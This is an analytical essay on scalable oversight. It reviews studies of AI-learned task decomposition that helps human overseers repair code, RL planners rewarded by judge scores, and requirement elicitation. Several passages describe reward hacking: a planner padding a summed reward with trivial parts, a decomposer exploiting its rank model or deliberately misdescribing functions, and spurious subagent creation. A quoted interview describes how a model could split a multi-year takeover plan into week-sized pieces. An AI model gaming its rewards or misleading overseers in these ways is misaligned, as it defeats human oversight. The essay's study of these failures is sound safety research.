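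The less helpful split had separate functions for checking the input, setting up the list of chests, making a move and calculating the answer. The more helpful split had only three functions, which read the input, checked whether the game could end, and calculated the answer. With every impossible case together in one short function, repairers could quickly see that this part was fine and that the bug must be in the calculation. The less helpful split handled one impossible case, a row with a single chest, inside the calculation. The critique of that version recommended splitting a program "around logical breakpoints, but not syntax".

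The researchers ended up with five such pairs, which they used as worked examples in the prompts for three models:

1. The critique model reads a puzzle and a first, plain split of the program, and writes down what would make that split hard to debug.
2. The refine model rewrites the split to address the critique, with instructions to change nothing else.
3. The rank model compares two candidate splits and predicts which would have the higher assistive value. Its choice decides which version the person receives.

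All three were GPT-4 with different prompts. Nobody adjusted the model's weights, so it learned only by picking up a pattern from examples in the prompt. This is a limited form of training, but it meets the definition of learned decomposition because the splits improved using data on what had helped people. Writing out the critique as a separate step also lets a user edit it, for example to ask for a finer split of one difficult loop.

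The critique step seems to have helped. In comparisons with a version that skipped it, the full method won 58.8% of the time and lost 35.3%. But the rank model, which is part of the method, judged these comparisons, and no one repaired programs to confirm the result.

### Keeping the bugs in

A decomposer might fix or add a bug while reorganising a program. If it fixed one, people could finish repairs faster only because they had less to repair. For every method in the study, the researchers therefore ran each program before and after splitting, and rejected the split if the outputs on the test cases differed. The decomposer then tried again, up to eight times, and if it still failed, the person received the original program. Failures were rare: 98.8% of GPT-4's plain splits left the outputs unchanged, as did 92.9% of Code-LLaMA-13B's.

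This check compares two versions of the same program, so it needs inputs but no correct answers. It could therefore be used on problems nobody has solved, as long as a computer can run the answer. Someone could check a spreadsheet like the clinic's budget by changing a few wages and confirming that both versions give the same surplus, but there is no obvious equivalent for a legal opinion.

The check also doesn't cover the functions' descriptions. A function described as "checks whether the game can end" could do something slightly different and still leave the outputs unchanged. A decomposer will occasionally misdescribe a function by accident, and a dishonest one could do so on purpose.

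Asking GPT-4 for critiques, rewrites and rankings is slow and expensive, so Wen and colleagues also trained Code-LLaMA-13B to split programs directly, using the GPT-4 system's finished splits as examples, a process called distillation. The rank model rated the distilled model's splits much better than those of the untrained Code-LLaMA and moderately better than plain GPT-4 splits. The distilled model was the only decomposer in the study whose weights changed in training, and no human repairers tried its splits.

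### 177 hours of repairs

Thirty programmers, mostly college students, worked for a total of 177 hours. Eleven were experts who could solve the hard problems on LeetCode, a practice website, and six of those experts had won medals in national or international olympiads. The other 19 could solve medium problems but rarely hard ones. For the main test, the researchers drew 30 problems at random from two public collections, APPS and Code-Contests, after removing those GPT-4 had solved outright.

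Each repairer received the puzzle, some example tests and one version of GPT-4's program. There were four versions:

- the original program
- a mechanical split that moved every loop and every if-statement into a function of its own
- a plain split by GPT-4, prompted with examples that the researchers had written themselves
- the learned split

| | Original program | Learned split |
|---|---|---|
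| Non-experts, fully correct repairs | 30.0% | 63.3% |
| Experts, fully correct repairs | 56.7% | 90.0% |

In both groups, the learned split raised the number of fully correct repairs by ten out of 30, from 9 to 19 for non-experts and from 17 to 27 for experts. The "33.3% more problems" reported for non-experts in the abstract means percentage points; they solved more than twice as many. Non-experts with the learned split repaired only two more programs than experts without it, so it is safer to say that the two groups performed about equally.

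People also worked faster. Non-experts took 40 minutes to get the original programs to pass an average of 68% of tests, but only 12 minutes with the learned split, making them 3.3 times as fast. Experts were 2.4 times as fast. Wen and colleagues found the improvements in both speed and correctness statistically significant.

The comparison with the original program combines two effects, the benefit of having any split and the benefit of learning from people's repairs. The two other splits help to separate them. The learned split beat both of them on speed and on the quality of the final programs, and repairers rated it much more helpful, so learning contributed something, but it does not account for the whole ten-program gain.

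The mechanical split produced the most functions, 4.5 per program on APPS compared with 3.1 for the learned split. It also had the lowest cyclomatic complexity, a standard measure of how many paths a program can take through its branches and loops. Yet it didn't help people much. A decomposer trained to make the pieces as small and simple as possible would have produced a similar split.

Some of the learned splits that helped most gave special cases their own functions. In a game played with piles, one function handled empty piles and another handled equal piles, which led repairers to notice that the program lacked a third special case it needed. This is encouraging, because checks on the parts of a finished answer can easily miss omissions. Other splits made the overall plan visible. In a puzzle about doors, one function toggled all the doors by calling another that toggled a single door,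 which made it obvious that the program treated each door separately even though the puzzle linked them.

The gains came mostly from hard problems, which took non-experts over 40 minutes to repair. Easy problems, which took under 25 minutes, benefited very little. We want this pattern from an oversight method, since people need little help with programs they can already fix. But part of the contrast may be a statistical artefact. Each program was repaired only a few times, so some problems probably counted as hard because the person who got them was unusually slow that day. Those problems would have looked easier on a second attempt even without a better split.

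The procedure also has some oddities. The written instructions told people to stop once the program passed every hidden test or they had worked for more than 30 minutes, but Wen and colleagues report that some repairs lasted at least 68 or 74 minutes. They do not explain the difference, which matters because the measure depends on when timing stops. The instructions also encouraged people to use any functions they found. Repairers could see whether their program was split up, so some may have tried harder with the versions that looked more organised.

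### Guessing which split will help

At the study's rate of $30 an hour, 177 hours of timed repairs cost about $5,300 and produced a modest number of scores. Asking programmers which of two splits looks more useful, much as people compare answers in RLHF, would be much cheaper.

Wen and colleagues tested this on pairs of splits whose assistive values they had already measured. They asked three programmers to say, without repairing anything, which split in each pair would help more. The majority was right 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. They also gave the same pairs to language models, with and without examples from the repair data.

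| How the better split was predicted | Correct |
|---|---|
| Lower cyclomatic complexity | 48.4% |
| Programmers' majority vote | 49.5% |
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 54.3% |
| GPT-3.5, with examples | 62.5% |
| GPT-4, no examples | 66.7% |
| GPT-4, with examples | 78.1% |

The study's most important result is probably that programmers could not tell from first impressions which split would help with debugging. A decomposer trained on those impressions would have learned nothing useful about debugging, though it might have learned to produce splits that look tidy. People's ratings after a repair were more informative, since they were higher for the splits that had made the work faster.

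Still, the repair data account for only part of the 78.1%. GPT-4 was already right two times out of three without any examples, and the examples added 11.4 points. It had evidently already learned a fair amount about debugging, perhaps from programmers' complaints in its training data.

Research on chess supports judging help by what the person does with it. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, point out that always recommending the best move assumes the player will find the best follow-up moves too. If the player can't, a move that is weaker in theory may be better advice. Similarly, the most elegant way to split a program is of little use to someone who can't follow it.

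The rank model could also reduce the work needed for training, because it scores a split without anyone repairing it. Reinforcement learning would benefit most, since it needs a very large number of scores. But the rank model still picks the wrong split in more than a fifth of pairs, and a decomposer trained against it for long enough could learn to exploit those mistakes.

### Models as judges

Overseers may themselves be models, so the researchers also tested whether the splits helped GPT-4 judge its own programs. GPT-4 read each program and labelled it correct or incorrect.

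| Version of the program | Correct verdicts, APPS | Correct verdicts, Code-Contests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.2% | 26.7% |
| Mechanical split | 30.0% | 46.7% |
| Plain GPT-4 split | 32.7% | 53.1% |
| Learned split | 42.9% | 62.5% |

The learned split did best on both collections. It also helped a weaker judge, raising GPT-3.5's accuracy on GPT-4's APPS programs from 6.1% to 22.4%, above the 10.2% that GPT-4 achieved on its own unsplit programs. Wen and colleagues present this as evidence that decomposition can help a weak model supervise a stronger one.

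The figures are less impressive than they look. Most of these judges did worse than a coin toss, which would be right about 50% of the time on a yes-or-no question. GPT-4 had solved only 18.3% of the APPS problems and 6.3% of those from Code-Contests, so a judge that rejected every program would have been right at least 81% of the time. The judges must have been approving nearly everything. Splitting the programs made them reject more, which raised their accuracy because most programs were wrong. A single accuracy figure can't show whether they had become better at telling good programs from bad ones or just more likely to reject any program.

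Repair is a stricter test, because the overseer has to correct the program, not just suspect that it is wrong. When GPT-4 tried to repair its original programs, no more of them passed every test than before. With the learned split, the share of correct programs rose to 21.7% on APPS and 12.5% on Code-Contests. The splits helped GPT-4 a little, but they helped people far more. Even the non-experts fully repaired 19 of the 30 incorrect programs they worked on.

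### Where assistive value can be measured

Calculating assistive value requires scoring half-finished repairs. Hidden tests make this easy for contest problems, but they also make a human overseer unnecessary, because they already show whether a program is right. The method is useful for oversight only if a decomposer can learn from problems with known answers and then help with problems whose answers are unknown. This is possible in principle, since the rank model and the other two models can run without tests, but the study did not try it.

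An accountant might plant a dozen errors in the clinic's past budgets, give managers the budgets split up in different ways, and time how long they take to find and correct the errors. The share of errors corrected would replace the share of tests passed. A decomposer trained on those records could then split next year's budget. But the accountant can plant only errors they think of, and the splits that expose those may not expose a mistake that no accountant has seen before. For a fuzzy task, such as deciding whether the clinic should expand, even the accountant could not measure the share of errors corrected.

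The hidden tests used for scoring also gave feedback to repairers, who could submit their program as often as they liked and see how many tests it passed. Someone who saw 28 out of 40 knew the program was still wrong and could tell immediately whether an edit had helped. Repairers also knew from the start that their program needed debugging. The study therefore measured how fast people can fix a program they know is broken, but an overseer often has to work out whether anything is broken. Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment had a similar flaw.

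In Wen and colleagues' later study of RLHF, the evaluators were closer to an overseer's position because they had no hidden tests to consult. RLHF made programs harder to judge partly by making them less modular, the opposite of what the learned decomposer did. The wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators gave up on following the logic and relied on their own tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of those tests but only 26.8% of the full test set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed at least one of the evaluators' tests.

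A good decomposer might untangle such programs and make their errors visible again, but nobody knows, because the 2024 repair study used ordinary mistakes. Wen and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with the lack of experiments on errors that people tend to overlook. According to the RLHF study, most research on helping human evaluators through decomposition, debate or other methods has the same gap.

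The study also offers little evidence about overseers with no technical training. Its "non-experts" could program well enough to repair nearly a third of these programs unaided. Splitting the pirate program into three functions would bring the clinic manager no closer to finding the bug. Wen and colleagues left to future work both the study of novices and non-programmers and the training of the decomposer by reinforcement learning.

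### Contests and successors since 2024

The accuracy figures from 2024 are out of date. GPT-4 failed most of the problems, which left enough broken programs to repair. In 2026 the best systems beat the best human contestants. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes a system that scored 535.4 out of 600 on the problems of that year's International Olympiad in Informatics, under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions. The top human scored 498.27, and a gold medal required 361.12. The system's own developers reported the result.

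An OpenAI system did even better at the AtCoder World Tour Finals, an annual contest in Japan for a dozen of the world's strongest programmers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), it solved all five algorithm problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the five problems included two that none of the 12 human finalists solved.

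Such results make the study harder to repeat. The hidden tests still work, so researchers can still calculate assistive value. But they would need problems that current models get wrong and that people can still repair with help, and few contest problems now meet both conditions. A new version of the study would probably have to use larger pieces of software, where models still make mistakes but the tests are less complete.

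The finding about first impressions should hold true for longer than the scores, because it concerns people. But it rests on one study, and nobody appears to have published a replication of the human experiment. *ELABORATION* (Yang, Liu and colleagues), the most closely related later work on contest problems, instead classifies the kinds of feedback that people can give a model at each stage of solving a problem, and provides a dataset for comparing them.

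The clearest successor is the work of Zhou and colleagues, who split up what the user wants before the model writes anything. In their tests, replacing open conversation with simple choices raised the score for a website's core functions by 4.7%. Using each answer to update the remaining questions helped more, with a gain of 11.7% even when a small model did the updating. Claude Opus 4.5 also built websites from the requirements documents and then judged them. It found that they satisfied 65.6% of the user's requirements, compared with 33.8% for sites built without asking the user any questions.

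Zhou and colleagues' training signal is how seldom a user answers "don't care". It needs no hidden tests, so it is available for many tasks where assistive value isn't. But it is a weaker signal, because a user can care about every question and still end up with a bad website, whereas a high assistive value means that someone repaired the program. Zhou and colleagues left supervising the code itself largely to future work. Once the model has turned the approved requirements into thousands of lines of code, the user still has to find out whether the code meets them.

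## Can reinforcement learning train a model to break tasks down for a weaker overseer?

Wen and colleagues taught a model to split programs by showing it five pairs of examples. Reinforcement learning would instead score many different splits that the model tries and adjust the model's weights to make high-scoring splits more likely. Nobody would have to supply examples of good splits, so the model could in principle become better at splitting tasks than any person. But the model will learn to produce whatever the score rewards, so the results depend heavily on how the score is built.

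No published experiment appears to have carried out the full process of using reinforcement learning to train a model to break tasks down for a weaker overseer. The closest work is a 2025 proposal without experiments, a 2026 study that trained a model to ask users better questions, and several systems that learned to split tasks to improve accuracy or speed.

### A planner that delegates to its judge

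The proposal comes from *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (Mai, Kaczér and colleagues, 2025). It responds to iterated amplification's reliance on a person to split hard tasks, which Mai and colleagues call a strong assumption and very expensive in their slides. They also object to recursive reward modelling because, as they read it, people supervise only the first round and models supervise models after that. Human values change over time, so they want training to keep drawing on people's current views.

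Their design has three components. A planner splits tasks and recombines the results. A human-level model, trained by people to reflect their values, solves and judges the parts. A verifier, a program that applies fixed rules, tests whether the complete answer is correct.

Suppose the clinic from earlier wants a staff rota for the coming year. A program can check that every shift has a nurse and that nobody exceeds the legal working hours. The human-level model is needed to judge whether the rota treats people decently, for instance by not giving the newest nurse every Christmas shift.

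For each hard task, the pseudocode runs through twelve lines:

- **Line 1:** The planner splits the task into subtasks, such as "share out the bank holidays" and "draft the rota for March".
- **Lines 2 and 3:** The procedure creates two empty lists, one for partial solutions and one for their scores.
- **Lines 4 to 8:** For each subtask, the human-level model writes a solution and then scores it. The procedure adds the solution and the score to the lists.
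- **Line 9:** The planner recombines the partial solutions into a complete rota.
- **Line 10:** The verifier checks the rota against the original task and returns a correctness reward, R.
- **Line 11:** A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the planner. The reward is R plus the sum of the partial scores.
- **Line 12:** The procedure returns the updated planner, which moves on to the next task.

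An outer loop repeats this indefinitely. Before each pass through the hard tasks, people retrain the human-level model on a separate set of tasks that they can judge themselves. If the staff come to care more about free weekends, the human-level model picks up that preference first, and the planner then learns it through the scores. People never see any part of the rota and influence the planner only through the human-level model, although the project's web page, *Scalable Oversight by Learning to Decompose Tasks*, also allows for a human judge.

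The human-level model scores its own partial solutions. The planner doesn't write these solutions, so it can raise their scores only by choosing different subtasks. Training therefore favors subtasks that the human-level model can do well, as intended. But if the human-level model misinterprets a subtask and is confident in its answer, the score will still be high.

Only the verifier checks the planner's own contributions, in lines 1 and 9. Since the other model works at human level, anything superhuman about the final answer has to come from the large number of parts or from how the planner splits and recombines them. Mai and colleagues expect that if the parts are aligned, the whole will be too. They call this part-to-complete generalization and leave the hypothesis to be tested in experiments.

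The design also assumes that an aligned human-level model already exists and that its values stay consistent from one part to the next. It doesn't address inner alignment, meaning whether the planner's own objectives match the ones it was rewarded for.

The need for a verifier is the most restrictive assumption. Mai and colleagues point to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that learned to plan and correct itself from a verifier's checks on its solutions, as a sign that such training is feasible. Such checks work for mathematics and code, and would work for a rota's legal requirements, but no program can verify that the clinic's budget is a good one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes a possible way around this, in which developers could train an agent on a checkable substitute for a fuzzy task, then use an oversight protocol to find out whether its good behaviour carries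 over to the real one. But this requires a protocol that already works on fuzzy tasks, which is what the planner was supposed to provide.

*A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Yan and Lipton, 2024) assumes that people can give feedback only on outputs below a certain size. This size limit takes the place of "human-level" and is easier to measure. A developer can enforce a length limit directly, whereas the planner has to discover by trial what the human-level model can handle.

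For results, the project's page lists the position paper and a conference talk. It also lists robustness to reward hacking (earning a high score in ways that defeat the score's purpose) as one of the project's central questions.

### What the sum rewards

Line 11 has a problem that Mai and colleagues do not discuss. This analysis is my own, and the numbers are invented. The proposal does not specify a scale for either score, so I assume that the human-level model scores each part from 0 to 1, and that the verifier gives 1 for a correct whole and 0 for a wrong one.

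One planner splits the rota into three substantial parts. Each part scores 0.9 and the finished rota is correct, which scores 1, so the reward is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 1 = 3.7. Another planner asks how many days there are in each month of the year, and all twelve answers score 1. It then assembles a rota that leaves half the shifts empty, and the verifier gives it 0, so the reward is 12. Four of these questions would have been enough to exceed the first planner's reward.

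Each extra question answered perfectly adds as much reward as getting the whole task right, so training would encourage the planner to add more questions. Giving the verifier a larger weight only raises the number of trivial questions needed to beat an honest split. If a correct whole earned 10 points, the honest split would earn 12.7, and thirteen trivial questions would beat it. The weight protects correct answers only if the number of parts is capped and the weight exceeds the cap. Even then, a planner with a correct rota would score higher by adding trivial questions.

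Mai and colleagues argue that decomposition makes the system harder to game because every component has to pass a check. But if the reward is the sum of the component scores, the easiest way to game it is to add components that are sure to pass.

Developers have seen similar behaviour in practice. The team behind Kimi, an AI assistant from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, trained its K2.5 model to divide work among subagents that run in parallel. The model tended to do everything alone, so the team rewarded it for creating subagents. This encouraged what the team calls "spurious parallelism", in which the model creates many subagents without dividing the task meaningfully. To prevent this, the team also rewarded completed subtasks. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) reports that the full reward is a weighted sum of terms for performance,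 parallel work and finished subtasks, but that too little has been published for anyone to reproduce the training. Rewarding finished subtasks rules out empty ones, but the model could still earn the reward with trivial subtasks, which are the easiest to finish.

Summing scores also causes problems when the scored parts are steps in a model's reasoning. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports that a model trained on summed step scores produced more and more steps deliberating about the problem, which scored well, and fewer steps attempting to solve it.

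### Averaging and other repairs

The obvious fix is to divide the sum by the number of parts. The twelve questions about the calendar then score 1, and the honest split scores 1.9. The table compares this average with the original sum and with counting only the lowest-scoring part, which *Stop Summation* proposes for reasoning steps. Each figure includes the verifier's point where the whole is correct.

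| Split | Sum | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve trivial parts at 1, wrong whole | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Three substantial parts at 0.9, correct whole | 3.7 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Two parts at 1 and one at 0.2, correct whole | 3.2 | 1.73 | 1.2 |
| The same bad part among eleven at 1, correct whole | 12.2 | 1.93 | 1.2 |
| One trivial part at 1, correct whole | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Averaging lets the planner hide a bad part by adding parts that score well. Suppose the part that scored 0.2 gives all the Christmas shifts to the newest nurse. As one of three parts, it lowers the reward to 1.73. If the planner adds nine more questions about the calendar, the reward rises to 1.93, slightly above that of the honest split, even though the newest nurse still has every Christmas shift.

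Counting only the lowest score prevents this, but it makes splitting risky when the judge is unreliable. If the human-level model wrongly gives 5% of good parts a low score, a good three-part split has a 14% chance of getting a low score, and a good twelve-part split has a 46% chance. The planner would learn to use fewer, larger parts, which are harder to judge.

Neither version fixes the problem in the last row. The planner can still ask one trivial question, build the whole rota itself, and get the maximum reward. The human-level model approves everything it is shown but doesn't see the important work.

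*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) concludes that credit for intermediate actions should depend on final success. If line 11 multiplied the average score by the verifier's result, a wrong rota would earn nothing, even if its parts scored well. But the planner that built the rota by itself would earn 1, compared with 0.9 for the honest split.

*Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the freelancing platform Upwork, uses a stricter version. The agent grades its own work on each subtask from 1 to 5, but the grades can only divide up the reward the environment has already given, so the agent gains nothing by inflating all its grades. If an attempt earns 0.4 and the agent grades its two subtasks 5 and 2, the first receives 0.32 and the second 0.08. On a set of simulated science experiments that take up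 to 30 turns, this method beat training on the undivided reward by 11.5 percentage points, because the agent no longer lost credit for gathering the right materials when it later misread the result. On two other benchmarks, where the subtasks tended to succeed or fail together, the difference was within noise.

But their method can't simply replace line 11. People write the list of subtasks in advance for each kind of task, which prevents the model from padding the list but also means it doesn't learn to split tasks. The total reward also comes entirely from the environment, so if the verifier passed the rota, the planner would collect the full reward even if the human-level model objected to every part. In Mai and colleagues' design, human values reach the planner only through those objections.

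The same difficulty arises with a fix that worked for video editing. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a judge rewarded an editing agent for good habits, such as inspecting the footage and reflecting on its work. When the weight on this reward was fixed, the habits kept scoring better while the results got worse. The agent spent so long on them that 44.1% of its attempts hit the limit before finishing, compared with 0.3% when only the result counted. Reducing the weight to zero partway through training mitigated the problem. That is reasonable for editing, where the habits mattered only as a means to a better video, but a planner trained that way would finish its training with no reward for how its parts were judged.

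None of these schemes rewards the planner for leaving substantial work in the parts. Mai and colleagues recommend doing so, and call it balanced subtask complexity. Parts should take roughly human-level intelligence to understand and verify, because simpler parts push the difficulty into the recombining step. But line 11 contains no term for this. One way to add it would be to have a weaker model assemble the parts as well and let the verifier check that version too. A weaker model could make a decent rota from three good thirds of one, but it couldn't make one from the number of days in each month. Scoring splits by how much they help a person repair the answer, as assistive value does, would also expose trivial parts, but it would take many hours of human work.

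### Small choices before the work begins

Zhou and colleagues sidestep the problem of judging partial solutions by splitting what the user wants. The clinic manager may be unable to judge a database design, but she can say whether patients should book appointments online. The procedure works as follows:

1. The user makes a short request, such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform". The model turns it into a tree with five main branches: product overview, core functions, non-functional requirements (such as speed and security), business rules, and user experience.
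2. The model works through the tree one branch at a time. At each end point the user picks or ranks options, or answers "don't care" or "don't know".
3. It condenses the answers into a short statement of preference and adds that to a running record.
4. A model revises the rest of the tree in light of the record, so a user who wants no accounts won't face questions about passwords.
5. When no end points remain, a writing model produces a requirements document from the tree and the record.

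Zhou and colleagues built 37 test cases from real websites. They collected each site's interface components and public descriptions, then had a language model use them to write a requirements document. This document was the target, representing what the user secretly wanted, and they invented a vague opening request to go with it. The score for each case was the share of the target's requirements that the new document satisfied.

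DeepSeek-R1 simulated the user. Its prompt contained the target document and instructions to act as a non-expert. GPT-5 and Claude were unsuitable because they did not give "don't care" or "don't know" as answers. To check the simulation, the researchers gave people 272 half-finished dialogues with the target documents and asked them to answer the next question. People agreed with one another 72.2% of the time. When they agreed, DeepSeek-R1's answer matched theirs 67.7% of the time.

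| Writing model | Coding tool, no questions | Free conversation | Tree of choices | Gain over the better alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 | 19% |

The 54% improvement reported in the abstract compares the tree with free conversation for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With that model, conversation did worse than asking the user nothing. When using the tree, Gemini could not reliably produce the required format, so OpenAI's o4-mini made the revisions for it.

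The 33% gain for GPT-5 also looks too high. The tree leads free conversation by 0.167 overall, but by only 0.077 to 0.128 on each of the five branches. The overall lead could not exceed the largest branch lead if both overall scores were averaged the same way, so they must weight the branches or the test cases differently, and the paper does not explain how. A plain average of the branch scores gives free conversation 0.569, which reduces the gain to about 18%. The tree still scores higher with all three models, but for Claude the margin is small, and with 37 cases it could be chance.

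Another language model did the grading. Three models from different companies agreed on 87% to 90% of verdicts across 80 evaluations, and human annotators found only 0.5% of the individual requirements unreasonable. Human judges scored the finished websites that ran successfully and also preferred the ones built from the tree. These results are better evidence for the grading than for the claim about non-experts, which rests on the one person who worked through ten cases.

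In one of those real dialogues, the user wanted a tool that measures how fast a website loads around the world. The model asked about the style of alerts, the definition of "slow" and the countries to cover, and marked one option in each list as recommended. The user answered "recommended" to the first two questions and made their own choice only about the countries. The model's recommendations may well have been sensible, but on those two questions it was in effect supervising itself. The final document also missed two of the target's requirements that a non-expert would be unlikely to ask for, a way for other programs to use the tool and a command-line version.

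### Training the questioner

In the second half of the study, Zhou and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve the model that asks the questions. They first trained a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to imitate 700 examples, then trained it on conversations with a simulated user. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the documents and o4-mini revised the tree. Training covered only the first two branches, leaving the other three to test whether the skill carried over.

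The researchers tried three rewards. The user reward is minus the share of a conversation's answers that were "don't care". The outcome reward is the score of the final document. The progressive reward measures whether, after each end point, the new preference brought the record closer to the target. The full reward is the sum of the user and progressive rewards, divided by the number of end points, plus half the outcome reward. Dividing by the number of end points keeps the model from increasing its reward just by asking about more topics.

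| Rewards used | Same set-up as in training | GPT-5 writes and revises |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 0.532 | 0.616 |
| User | 0.536 | 0.629 |
| User and outcome | 0.532 | 0.655 |
| User, outcome and progressive | 0.559 | 0.659 |

Zhou and colleagues also give the starting score in the first row as 0.527, which makes the user reward look twice as effective. The five branch scores average 0.532, so the improvement from user feedback alone was about 0.004. On the three branches left out of training, the average fell from 0.500 to 0.487. When GPT-5 wrote the documents, the same model did slightly better on those branches than before. Zhou and colleagues call the result exciting because feedback from a weak supervisor was enough to improve a stronger model. Improvements this small on 37 cases are weak support for that claim, although the training curves do show the reward and the score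 rising together.

The full reward did better, raising the score on the untrained branches to 0.518 in the original set-up and from 0.606 to 0.640 with GPT-5. In the original set-up, adding the outcome reward to the user reward did not improve the score, but adding the progressive reward as well did. This is useful evidence for rewarding parts of a task as well as the whole. But the outcome and progressive rewards both require knowing what the user really wants, which the researchers knew only because they had written it down beforehand. These rewards play the same role as the hidden tests in Wen and colleagues' study.

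For oversight, I think the user reward has a more basic flaw. It penalises questions the user finds irrelevant ("don't care") but not questions the user cannot understand ("don't know"). The reward therefore trains the model to ask about things that matter to the user, but not to ask in a form the user can answer. Penalising "don't know" as well would be an easy change, though a model might then avoid difficult subjects when it ought to explain them. The number of questions fell during training, which Zhou and colleagues interpret as efficiency. They are probably right, since the scores held up, but a model can also avoid "don't care" by asking only a few safe questions.

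### Splits that only have to work

Most research on training models to split tasks aims instead to get more answers right. Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning Elevates Test-Time Scalability*, trained small models to solve competition mathematics this way. The model writes four lists of subproblems for each problem. It then makes eight attempts with each list, working through the subproblems before giving a final answer. Each attempt earns a reward if its final answer is correct. A list earns a reward if at least one of its eight attempts succeeds, or if all 32 attempts across the four lists fail.

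Nobody checks the answers to the subproblems, because no answer key for them exists. Liang and colleagues argue that checking the final answer is an adequate substitute, since solving the subproblems correctly should make a correct final answer more likely. They prove that the two cannot be negatively related, assuming the final answer depends on the subproblems. That is enough to train a solver but not to reassure an overseer, who wants to know whether these particular subproblems are right. A list of subproblems still earns its reward if it leads the model to a wrong answer seven times out of eight.

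The table shows the share of problems that a 4-billion-parameter model solved in one attempt, averaged over four sets of competition problems.

| | Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | Splitting into subproblems |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.7% | 40.2% |
| After training in that style | 37.5% | 46.1% |

Liang and colleagues report that splitting problems into subtasks beat the ordinary method by 8.6 points. Over half of that gap arose because the ordinary method got worse during training. Splitting scored 3.4 points higher than the model did before any training. In a longer run on the hardest problems, splitting led the ordinary method by 1.4 points.

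*Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a similar design, with a separate decomposer. The decomposer writes subquestions that a second model receives as tips. Its reward is the quality of the subquestions, measured with the help of a stand-in for the second model, multiplied by a score for correct format. Here too, the subquestions are meant to help another model solve the problem, and no person is involved.

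Rewarding accuracy alone gives such systems no incentive to produce parts that people can judge. Two splits that lead to the same final answer get the same reward, even if one is clear and the other is unintelligible. If the unintelligible split is right slightly more often, training will favor it. Suppose the clinic's model is right 70% of the time when it splits a budget into items that the manager can compare with her own records, and 72% of the time when it uses a more abstract split that she can't follow. A reward for accuracy would select the abstract split. But if she catches and corrects half the errors in the readable version, her final budget is right 85% of the time.

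Readable splits and accurate splits will often coincide, because dividing a problem at sensible points makes it easier for everyone. GPT-4's plain splits helped Wen and colleagues' programmers somewhat, even before anyone had trained it on their repairs. But the reward doesn't ensure this overlap, and Liang and colleagues' experiments show how training can remove it. They had to require at least three subproblems per list, because without that rule the model stopped producing useful subproblems and went back to solving each problem directly. The sum in Mai and colleagues' reward encourages the opposite failure, in which the planner would produce as many parts as it could.

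Even with the rule, training made the model less likely to work through its own subproblems. Before training, 72.1% of its solutions did so explicitly, one by one. During the longer training run on hard problems, this share fell to 42.6% while accuracy rose. More than half the solutions then lacked the parts that an overseer would check.

Liang and colleagues then rewarded only solutions that both reached the correct answer and addressed the subproblems in order. The share of solutions that addressed the subproblems in order, whether or not the final answer was right, rose to 92.1%, but accuracy was 45.2%, compared with 51.3% without the requirement. They call this difference an "alignment tax", a loss of performance in exchange for better-behaved output. The requirement was crude. It was met if the label of each subproblem appeared in the text, so a model could satisfy it without doing useful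 work under the labels. A reward based on whether a person could follow the parts might reduce accuracy less or more. Either way, a developer who cares only about the final answer has a reason to leave it out.

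## Can every hard task be broken into parts that a weaker overseer can judge?

Every method described so far assumes that a hard task has parts a weaker overseer can judge. Training can improve a decomposer's choice among the possible splits, but it can't help if no split produces parts the overseer can judge. Ought, a non-profit research laboratory, used the term "factored cognition" for the hopeful view that people can solve hard problems by combining many small contributions, even when each contributor knows very little about the rest of the work.

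Some tasks can clearly be broken into parts, including the five puzzles that Christiano and colleagues used in 2018. A much stronger hypothesis is that every task within a capable model's ability can be broken up. Oversight requires something between these two to be true, and it also requires the overseer to be able to judge the parts, which is harder than assigning them.

### Work that nobody understands as a whole

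Large organisations are the best evidence for the hypothesis. The engineer who designs an airliner's landing gear needs to know what load it will carry and how much space it has, but very little about how the engines burn fuel. Programmers use code libraries they have never read.

The classification of the finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry, is an extreme example from mathematics. About a hundred mathematicians proved it in pieces that fill more than 10,000 journal pages. Daniel Gorenstein, who had coordinated much of the work, announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but one piece had a gap. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed it in 2004 with a proof of more than a thousand pages.

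These contributors were experts, though, and they mostly judged work in their own fields. The clinic manager has to judge work by a model that knows more than she does about nearly every row of the budget. Airliners also go through test flights, which catch errors the engineers missed. So the success of large organisations shows that experts can divide work among themselves when real-world tests expose their mistakes. It is weaker evidence that a novice can supervise an expert piece by piece.

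Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of Resolution, a research organisation that works on aligning superintelligence, relied on a similar idea in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. The interviewer had raised an argument from Rohin Shah, Irving's former colleague at Google DeepMind, that models trained on tasks of a week or a month would not learn to take over the world, because a takeover would take longer. Irving called this completely wrong. He said a model could outline a multi-year plan in a week and then carry out components that each take less than a week, provided it could correct its errors along the way. He meant this possibility as a warning, but if long plans do divide into short pieces, that also helps the people who check the plans.

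### Can short contributions add up to a discovery?

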